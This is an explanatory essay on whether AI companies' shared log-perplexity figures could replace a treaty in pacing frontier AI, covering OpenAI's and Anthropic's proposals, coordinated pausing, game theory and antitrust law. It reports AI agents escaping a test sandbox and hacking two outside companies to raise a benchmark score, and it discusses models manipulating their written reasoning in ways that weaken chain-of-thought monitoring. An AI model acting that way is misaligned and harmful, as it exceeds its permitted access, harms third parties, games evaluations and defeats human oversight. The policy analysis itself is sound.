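# Can Shared Measurement by AI Companies Replace a Treaty in Pacing Frontier AI?

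## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Pacing frontier AI means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve, so that work on their safety can keep up. By December 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies had said they wanted something like this. No treaty, meaning a written agreement that binds states under international law, limited how far or how fast anyone could develop AI. But in November, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had published a record of how well its successive models predict text they have not seen, and had asked rival developers to adopt the same measure and use it to define agreed limits.

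The question is whether figures like these, if several companies reported them in the same way, could replace a treaty in slowing AI down or could only help to prepare one. Reporting by several companies is still hypothetical. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says other labs' figures were not available, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of another developer agreeing to the proposal.

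### Frontier developers and how they build a model

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly qualify. It is less clear which other companies do, because the frontier moves and companies behind it follow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow so closely. Whether a company half a year behind counts as "frontier" matters much more for setting a limit than for ranking companies, since that company may reach the limit half a year later.

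Developers build a model in roughly two stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which a very large computer repeatedly adjusts the model to improve at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text and code. This produces a base model, which has broad abilities but does not yet behave like an assistant. In the second stage, the developer may finetune the model on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well on a task. OpenAI says that pretraining creates the abilities and later training mostly draws them out, though it acknowledges that newer methods blur the boundary.

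Pretraining is also the most expensive and time-consuming stage, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) explains, so it is a natural stage at which to measure and slow AI development. OpenAI's published figures describe base models. In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it was delaying a pretraining run.

### Pacing, pausing and banning

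Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given the fullest definition of pacing by a company head. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies would take enough time to align their models (get them to pursue what their developers intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had. Pacing, as he defines it, does not mean halting training or technical progress. A pause stops development for a while. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. A ban forbids a kind of system altogether, and Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants one for AI far more capable than people.

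People, including those at AI companies, use these words loosely. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By November, Amodei (2026) was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable but arguing for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A single company can also pause training without doing much to pace AI development. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents, and that both were said to be working on more powerful models at the same time.

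ChinaTalk does not count holding back a finished model as pacing, because the developer's capabilities keep growing internally. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, for example, went offline for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls. A suspension like that interrupts customers' access but does not, by itself, slow the next training run.

Still, pacing is closer to pausing than Amodei's wording suggests. OpenAI wants developers to agree on a value that none of them will pass until they have reached a concrete safety milestone. A company that gets to the value early would have to stop there, at least along that dimension, and its engineers might reasonably call this a pause. Pacing differs from pausing because the stop has a trigger and a condition for ending it, and developers who have not reached the value carry on.

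### The July 2026 statement and what followed

Amodei's phrase comes from a statement that employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. The agents then hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

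*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a few sentences long. Its premise is that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. Society may therefore need a way to buy time, but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist. The signatories' only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop those technical and governance tools.

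On the first day, the list of signatories had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). About three quarters of the signatories worked at Anthropic (533) or OpenAI (330), while Google employed 191 and Meta 62. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. By 2 August the count had reached 1,324, and Willison (2026) noted that the signatories included Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative.

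The signatories were individuals, and their employers reacted differently. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement, Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company helped shape the statement's language.

The signatories did not call for an immediate slowdown in the statement. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said they did not want a pause but wanted the option of slowing down later. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this distinction allowed so many people to sign. Some signatories would go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example,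 wrote in a comment beside his signature that survival required coordinating to slow the race. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many people inside the labs want a way to slow AI development, but weak evidence about when they would want it used.

The rest of the year went as follows.

- 3 September: OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).
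- 3 September: Sponsors of US state AI laws called recent incidents a warning shot, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).
- September: Amodei published his first essay on pacing.
- September: OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work.
- By 21 September: Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had backed pacing without giving details, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reported.
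- 24 September: Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed calls for pacing by world leaders at the UN and asked for practical solutions.
- September: AI executives whom President Trump had brought together signed a White House accord, mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.
- 21 November: UN talks on autonomous weapons ended without binding limits, as told in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).
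- 22 November: OpenAI published its prediction-error figures and proposed common limits.
- Late November: UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by the next year.
- 30 November: Amodei published his second essay and disclosed Anthropic's training delay, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported.
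- 30 November: OpenAI's leaders proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

### Measurement, standard, limit, obligation

Announcements like these run together four things that come apart in practice.

A measurement is a reading, such as the log-perplexity of about 0.76 that OpenAI reports for one of its recent models on the company's own code (log-perplexity is average prediction error, so lower is better). A standard is an agreed way of taking the reading, with the same test text, unit and rules about which models count, so that readings from different companies can be compared. A limit is an agreed value that developers will not pass, either at all or until they have met some condition. An obligation is a limit that somebody can enforce against a developer who does not want to keep it.

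Each of these can exist without the next. A speedometer works on a road with no speed limit, and a speed limit is only advisory if no police or courts enforce it.

"Standard" is the word that causes most of the confusion. Pachocki, who wrote OpenAI's proposal, says he wants an industry standard that specifies a first limit on development, which treats a standard and a limit as one thing. Altman, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, linked the proposal to the labs' agreement under the White House accord to establish "standards and best practices", a phrase that could cover anything from a shared test set to a hard limit. As of December 2026, one company had published a measurement, but developers had not agreed on a standard for it or on a limit, and nobody was obliged to stay within any particular value.

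### What a treaty would have to do

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and that restraint makes sense for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Experts in Nolan's report say the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Together, these demands amount to five jobs.

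1. Set a common limit. The parties need to settle the quantity, the value, and what a developer has to show before going past it.
2. Assure each party about the others. OpenAI says it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs work to comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a real competitive cost.
3. Detect breaches. Assurance can run on what companies choose to show. Detection has to work on a company that is hiding something, for instance one that reports an older model's figure and leaves out its best.
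4. Make breaches costly. A developer that passes the limit has to lose more by it than it gains.
5. Bring in every capable party. A limit that binds three companies and leaves out a fourth rewards the fourth. This is a live problem even inside the United States, where, according to The Brussels Times, the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed.

How much the penalties matter depends on what the parties want, and the sources describe two different situations. Axios calls the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab gains by racing whatever the others do, though all would be better off if they all showed restraint. Wagman's condition fits an assurance game, in which each party prefers restraint as long as the others show it too. Trustworthy measurements might be most of what is needed in an assurance game, because the main obstacle is doubt about what the others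 will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, a company that learns its rivals have slowed down has a reason to speed up. OpenAI and Anthropic talk as if they were in an assurance game, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same things.

A substitute for a treaty, then, is anything that does these five jobs well enough. "Well enough" has to mean in comparison with a treaty that states might really sign, and the prospects for one are poor. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs* in Greek translation, sees little hope that the United States and China will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now. The talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging neighbor: Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had settled for talking about the issue for a 14th year. (Weapons that armies already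 use are probably harder to negotiate over than a training limit would be, so the comparison should not carry too much.)

"Substitute" can also mean three things. The first is full replacement, which would make the treaty unnecessary. Published figures, and any arrangements companies built around them, would have to do all five jobs and keep doing them as the money at stake grew and new developers caught up. The second is a temporary stand-in, which is easier because it only has to hold among the current leaders until governments act. If the wait were short, patchy coverage and mild penalties could be enough. But a stand-in might also lengthen the wait by letting governments feel that somebody was already dealing with the problem.

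Preparation requires even less. A shared measure that restrained nobody could still be useful preparation if it gave negotiators a quantity to write into a treaty and companies some practice in reporting it. Trager proposes an international standards body that could lay the groundwork for stricter measures, according to *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the essay. The July statement also called for preparation. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, went slightly further in a comment beside his signature, urging labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the US government got involved.

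## The case for measuring first

Four months after the July statement, OpenAI's leaders wrote two essays, eight days apart, on how companies could begin without waiting for governments. Together, the essays make a case for measuring AI progress before anyone has the power to limit it.

### What OpenAI's leaders proposed

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was the first to make this case, in an essay for the company on 22 November 2026. He argues that as a model gets better at predicting text, it acquires abilities that nobody designed, and that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which level of prediction error. Tests of particular skills become less informative as models improve. By the time of GPT-4, for example, models had largely mastered the tests that researchers used on GPT-2. Pachocki expects prediction error to stay informative for longer, even if AI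 systems take over much of the research. He therefore wants developers to compare their base models by log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

He proposes comparison as a first step. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate the next generation of models, and on how to attack each other's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) by the time anyone first uses such a model. He would base the first limit on log-perplexity and other measurements, and add further limits later. The milestone for passing the first limit would be a better ability to understand and monitor AI behavior.

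His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes as it works. Pachocki (2026) had explained in September, in *An Alien Mind*, why OpenAI needs a successor. The company tries not to train the written reasoning, so a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise, and they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining also lets them do more without writing out their reasoning. If so, each fall in prediction error tends to weaken the monitoring method OpenAI relies on most, so stopping at some level of prediction error until a better method exists is less arbitrary than it first looks.

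Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the second essay on OpenAI's behalf on 30 November. They propose limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations. They want the condition for passing the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor the models.

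Their reason for limits goes beyond Pachocki's. They think that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Engineers could in principle meet Pachocki's condition by building a better monitor, but that would not settle how much smarter than people an AI ought to be. Altman accepts this. In a post in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress in the immediate term and leaves that larger question to society. He also calls the whole proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

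Most of those details are missing. Pachocki gave neither a value nor a date for the first limit, as Business Standard noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. The closest he came to a value was saying that he expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. A limit meant to stop short of those abilities would have to be above 0.70, which leaves little room because OpenAI already had a model at about 0.76 when its run of mathematical breakthroughs began.

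Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology outlet, notes that Altman and Brockman also do not say in their essay who would verify that developers respected a limit or what would happen to one that did not, and that they give governments no specific role. OpenAI has thus sketched how a common limit might work and how rivals might reassure each other, but has left enforcement and the problem of unwilling developers for later.

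This omission would be fatal in a finished substitute for law, but OpenAI's leaders have mostly not claimed to offer one. In September Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety bars existed. He wanted those bars to be widely mandated and enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. In a separate report on its use of AI agents, OpenAI says companies should be required to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build more capable successors. The position is mainly about order, with measurement now, an agreed limit next, and enforcement when somebody can supply it. Altman and Brockman's version is easier to mistake for a replacement for law because they call only for standards that developers share.

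### Coordinated pausing, the 2023 version

Alaga and Schuett worked out much of the process three years earlier in *Coordinated pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. In their scheme, developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already on the market and holds back related research. Other developers are told of the failure and do the same. The first developer then contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting higher than the one that triggered the pause.

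They describe four ways of running this.

| Version | Who decides when work resumes | What holds a developer to the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer for itself | Public pressure and whistleblowers |
| Pausing agreement | The developers together | A contract with penalties, which the developers police |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests everybody's models | Agreements with the auditor, which has access to the models |
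| Legal requirement | A regulator | Investigations and fines |

Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions to the voluntary one, which they regard as a stopgap. They think the mutual auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable, and that the law should eventually require pausing. OpenAI's proposal is not yet as developed as their voluntary version, because nobody has set the value at which developers would be under pressure to stop.

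In the 2023 scheme, one failed test stops everyone who has a similar model, while under Pachocki's proposal each developer stops when its own model reaches the agreed value. Alaga and Schuett worried that a company that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and that a leader might trigger one dishonestly to hold rivals back. Pachocki's trigger is harder to abuse because a company cannot stop its rivals by reporting its own log-perplexity. It also works when nobody has a test for a particular danger, and Pachocki suspects that companies are not yet testing for the abilities that will come next.

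However, a company that stops at a score of 0.71 doesn't know what to fix, whereas it would if its model had helped design a pathogen. It knows only that its model predicts code very well and that such models have tended to surprise people. Its managers would have a hard time explaining to shareholders why that was a reason to stop.

Both schemes have a problem with what developers can do during a pause. Alaga and Schuett point out that developers could keep improving their methods on small models and then leap suddenly ahead when the pause ended. A company waiting at a log-perplexity limit could similarly save up computing power and better algorithms, then pass the next few limits faster than anyone had planned for.

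### Would companies slow down if their rivals did?

Nobody at OpenAI has numbered the steps of the argument, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Companies would slow down if their rivals did.
2. They cannot now see whether their rivals do.
3. A common number would show them.
4. Companies can publish a common number sooner than states can conclude a treaty.

If all of this is right, companies should start publishing now whether or not a treaty ever arrives.

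There is some evidence that companies would slow down together. The July signatories complained of pressure not to slow down *unilaterally*, and Altman told reporters that pacing was in everyone's interest, according to Axios. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 percent agreed that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. (What experts think labs ought to do is weak evidence about what labs would do.)

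The obvious objection is that the companies may be in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios estimates that the AI story supports roughly 40 percent of the stock market, and investors with that much at stake would probably reward any company that kept going. Some companies may also mean something different by slowing down. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, endorsed pacing in September but added that research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, which would leave the labs racing at full speed internally.

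Anthropic says different things about pacing to different audiences. thezvi points to the registration statement for its share offering, where the company told investors that its call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Investors can sue over false statements in such a document, so it is probably a better guide to the company's plans than an essay is. But Anthropic later delayed a training run, so the statement did not rule out slowing down.

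"Rivals" also has to include Chinese companies, because American labs fear handing them the lead. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought this worry was overblown, partly because they believed Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. That reason is much weaker now that those companies follow American labs so closely. Their other reasons, that a pause might be too short for anyone to catch up meaningfully and that export controls restrict China's supply of advanced chips, have held up better.

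### Would a common number let them see?

Companies can test a rival's models once they are on sale, but they cannot test the unreleased ones, which matter most for pacing. thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the model that hacked Hugging Face in July was an internal one. So the complaint that companies see only part of what their rivals have built is fair, and a figure for the best internal model would give rivals new information.

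Altman and Brockman of OpenAI want to know whether other labs work to comparable safety standards, and it is less clear that they could learn this from the figure. Log-perplexity measures how good a rival's base model is. OpenAI could learn that a competitor had reached 0.75 and still not know whether the competitor had tested the model properly, secured it or monitored its agents.

A series of figures is more useful than one. thezvi argues that it would be fine if companies' numbers were not comparable at first, because the path from one of a company's models to the next matters most. If a rival's prediction error stopped falling, that would look like pacing. But the rival might have run into technical trouble, or shifted its effort to the later stages of training, where log-perplexity misses much of the progress. It might also have left its best model out. (Companies also measure on different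 text and divide it into different tokens, which makes it harder to compare them.)

People who evaluate models for a living like the idea anyway. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that tests frontier AI, calls perplexity a natural metric to track and to set limits around. A colleague who writes as Tenobrus, also quoted by thezvi, is unsure that it is exactly right but prefers it to counting computing power, since much of the recent speed-up seems to come from using that power more efficiently. Their endorsement is comparative, which seems right because a limit needs some quantity, and a limit on computing power would miss a company that got twice as much out of the same machines.

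### Is publishing faster than a treaty?

Companies can publish measurements quickly. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on a Sunday, and Microsoft soon followed with a figure of its own. A treaty would need agreement from the US and other governments, but President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development and may clash over them with the incoming Democratic Congress, according to Business Standard.

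Securities law can delay the publication of even a single number, though. thezvi explains that Anthropic is in a "quiet period" until 14 December, during which US securities law restricts what a company that has just sold shares may say. After that, it still has to consider Section 11 of the Securities Act, which makes a company liable for important omissions from its registration statement. If Anthropic already had a log-perplexity figure, investors could ask why the statement left it out. These rules may well hold up publication, but a few weeks is short compared with the time it takes to negotiate a treaty.

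The main problem with the comparison is that a measurement is not an obligation. To create the equivalent of a treaty, companies would have to agree with their competitors to stop at a particular measured value, and competition law makes that much harder than publishing measurements. Alaga and Schuett identify obstacles in both EU and US law. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act contains a similar prohibition. They warn that American courts may not accept the public good as a defense. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, also expected antitrust problems, according to thezvi.

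Alaga and Schuett raise three possible ways to avoid antitrust problems. Companies could each announce a limit without discussing it with the others, or could let an independent auditor carry information between them. The US government could also shield them under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which it used during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies cooperate. Because this last option needs the government to act, companies can measure at their own speed but may have to wait for officials before they can safely agree to stop.

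Companies also quickly fall short of voluntary promises. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in the autumn to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. By December, thezvi judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they had not fully done so, partly because they had intellectual property to protect. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes among the July signatories, wants to start with more transparency at home but thinks transparency alone will not solve an international race.

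### Two companies, with numbers

How much a shared measurement could achieve depends on how much companies could gain by cheating. In a toy example, two companies each choose to pace or to race without knowing what the other will choose. The table shows one company's payoff in arbitrary units, and the other company faces the same choices.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company paces** | 4 | 0 |
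| **Company races** | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game. A company does best if both pace, and worst if it paces alone. Let p be the probability it assigns to its rival pacing. On average, pacing is then worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so pacing is at least as good as racing when p is at least 2/3.

So a company that thinks its rival is equally likely to pace or race will race (an expected payoff of 2.5, against 2 for pacing), even though it would much prefer that both paced. Its rival may reason the same way. Better information could lead both to pace without any punishment.

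The published information has to be fairly good. To raise a company's estimate of the chance that its rival is pacing from 1/2 to 2/3, a pacing rival must be twice as likely as a racing one to publish the figure the company sees. If the company's estimate starts at 1/5, the pacing rival must be eight times as likely to publish it. If a racing company could produce a flat line just by reporting last year's model, that line would be far too weak as evidence.

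If racing while the rival paces is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the company that races alone captures most of the market, and the other payoffs stay the same, then racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. That is more than the 4p from pacing for every possible p. Even a company that is certain its rival will pace gets 5 by racing and 4 by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round, no degree of confidence that the rival will pace makes pacing the better choice.

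If racing carries a penalty of at least 1, racing alone yields no more than 4, so two companies that expect each other to pace have no reason to stop pacing. With a penalty of 2, pacing is better than racing if the rival paces and equally good if the rival races, since both choices then yield 0. Between 1 and 2, the larger the penalty, the less confident a company needs to be that its rival will pace. At 1.5, it needs only to think its rival at least as likely to pace as to race. These are expected penalties, so if the measure catches only half of all cheats, the fine has to be twice as large.

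Some penalties exist without any law. Amodei says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. Losing good recruits hurts a company, but the harm may be small compared with what it could gain by racing alone. Contracts could impose larger penalties. Alaga and Schuett observe that a developer could break a contract that requires it to pause and pay the damages, so they suggest large penalties that rise with revenue. They also suggest that cloud providers could write pauses into their terms of service and restrict a developer's computing power until a pause ended. Either arrangement would use measurements as evidence, but somebody would still have to impose the penalty.

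Repetition can replace an outside penalty. Suppose the companies repeatedly play the second game, in which racing alone yields 5, and each will pace until it sees the other race, then race forever. A company that cheats gets 5 per period until its rival notices, and 2 per period after that. Let k be the number of periods before the rival notices, and let d be the discount factor, the weight a company gives to the next period compared with this one. A company has a low d if it is impatient or thinks the race may be over soon.

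Pacing forever is worth 4/(1 − d). Cheating is worth 5(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) while it goes unseen, plus 2d^k/(1 − d) afterwards. Multiplying both totals by 1 − d shows that restraint holds if 4 ≥ 5 − 3d^k, or equivalently d^k ≥ 1/3.

If the rival notices cheating after one period, d has to be at least about 0.33. The minimum rises to about 0.76 if noticing takes four periods, and to about 0.91 if it takes twelve. Suppose a period is a month, and a company cares about the future but sees a 20 percent chance each month that the race will end, so its d is 0.8. It would keep to an arrangement that exposed cheating within four months but break one that took five.

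Two companies would have less to gain by cheating if they measured and reported often. A company that reports only when it releases a model could cheat for as long as it kept the model to itself. If it reported during training, its rival would find out sooner. A rough monthly figure might therefore do more to keep both companies to the agreement than a precise annual one.

All of this assumes a later round in which to retaliate. If a lead of a few months is enough to win for good, the company that cheats never reaches the periods in which it gets 2, and a rival that spots the cheating promptly has still lost. Altman and Brockman of OpenAI say they want an industry in which many companies can succeed and no single one wins the race, and there the threat of retaliation would deter some cheating. But Pachocki, in his November essay for OpenAI, thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of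 fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. A company that reached those advances a few months early, and used them to find the next ones, might have little reason to care how its rivals responded to its numbers.

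## The case for binding rules

A company that expects to win the race outright has little reason to fear retaliation from rivals who catch it cheating, so something stronger has to restrain it. Supporters of binding rules think only governments can do this. Some would start with national law, above all in the United States, where the leading developers are. Others doubt that anything short of an agreement between the United States and China would be enough.

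### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants national law first. His plan for it has more detail than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). It began in September, when Amodei proposed three steps that companies and governments could take in any order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give a team of outside assessors, such as METR, lasting access much like an employee's. The assessors would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models.
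- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
- **Global coordination.** The US and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, bearing in mind how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require them at other companies. He considers evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. He would start with them, whereas OpenAI would start with a number and leave open who checks it.

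In November he turned the steps into an outline for a law. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, lists the outline's five principles in detail.

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and not only before a release. It would disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
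3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them. They could work for the government or for licensed private organizations, as supervisors do in banking.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
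5. **Pacing.** A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safety requirements that go with them. It would block the training or deployment of any model that passed a threshold without meeting the requirements. Amodei suggests CAISSI, the AI safety body at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

He wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz reports, so that states could go further. People could still sue a company that followed every rule but carelessly caused harm.

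The fifth principle closely resembles the thresholds that OpenAI's leaders propose, but Amodei adds most of what they left out by putting an agency in charge of the thresholds and letting it stop a company that disagrees. He does not give threshold values or settle which quantity the agency should use.

### How the waiting period would work

Amodei sees self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, Anthropic has used models for years for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, and no person takes part in or understands the process. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, so the law has to draw a line somewhere in between.

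A waiting period draws the line with a calendar. When a company finishes a much better model, it can study the model and use it for safety work, but the people trying to build the next one have to manage without it until the wait is over. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. (Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.)

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60–90 day wait delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are very uncertain, but small delays make sense because people and older models continue the research during the wait. A three-month wait therefore sets a company back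 by less than three months of progress. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams, thinks the proposed waits would still let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement.

Lifland's figures also depend on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei's wait applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could presumably take many small steps, none of them significant, and never have to wait. To prevent this, regulators could compare each new model with the last one that had completed its wait, but they would need a scale for the comparison. Log-perplexity is an obvious candidate, so companies might have to report it even under a law that set no limit on prediction error.

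### What Amodei says about voluntary standards

Amodei has never rejected binding rules. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared slow political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello. He still wanted the government to require testing for the gravest risks, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. By September, he was arguing that, since laws take time, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in parallel. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the passage, in which he adds that permanent embedded evaluators would make this work better.

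In November, Amodei put more emphasis on the limits of voluntary standards. thezvi quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he welcomed the White House accord on AI but argued that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says he therefore wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines.

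A simple calculation supports his argument. Suppose six companies sign a pledge and each is 95 percent likely to keep it, whatever the others do. The chance that all six keep it is 0.95^6, or about 74 percent, so there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one company breaks it. In practice the companies watch each other, so one broken promise would make the next more likely.

Six companies that signed the AI accord met US officials on 3 December to discuss how to carry it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" to have a committee of its own board review its compliance. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*,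 objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Deadlines and auditors are an improvement on a bare promise, but a company that missed the deadlines would be accountable mainly to itself.

Amodei has commented briefly and favorably on OpenAI's metric, which Diario TI reports he valued as a step toward a common measure of capability. His colleague Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve of pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Anthropic's leaders, then, would like both a shared measure and a law.

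It is less certain whether Anthropic will push for such a law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, also in Common Dreams, agrees with much of the November essay. But he says the only federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have kept the government from blocking a dangerous model unless the model posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Under Amodei's fifth principle, an agency could step in much earlier.

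### A draft agreement between states

An American law would bind companies in the United States. Amodei estimates that they are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, and he would protect that lead by tightening export controls on chips and cutting off China's remote access to data centers. American companies could then slow down for several months to be more careful. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would require slowing down for many years, longer than any American lead would allow, so an international deal is probably necessary.

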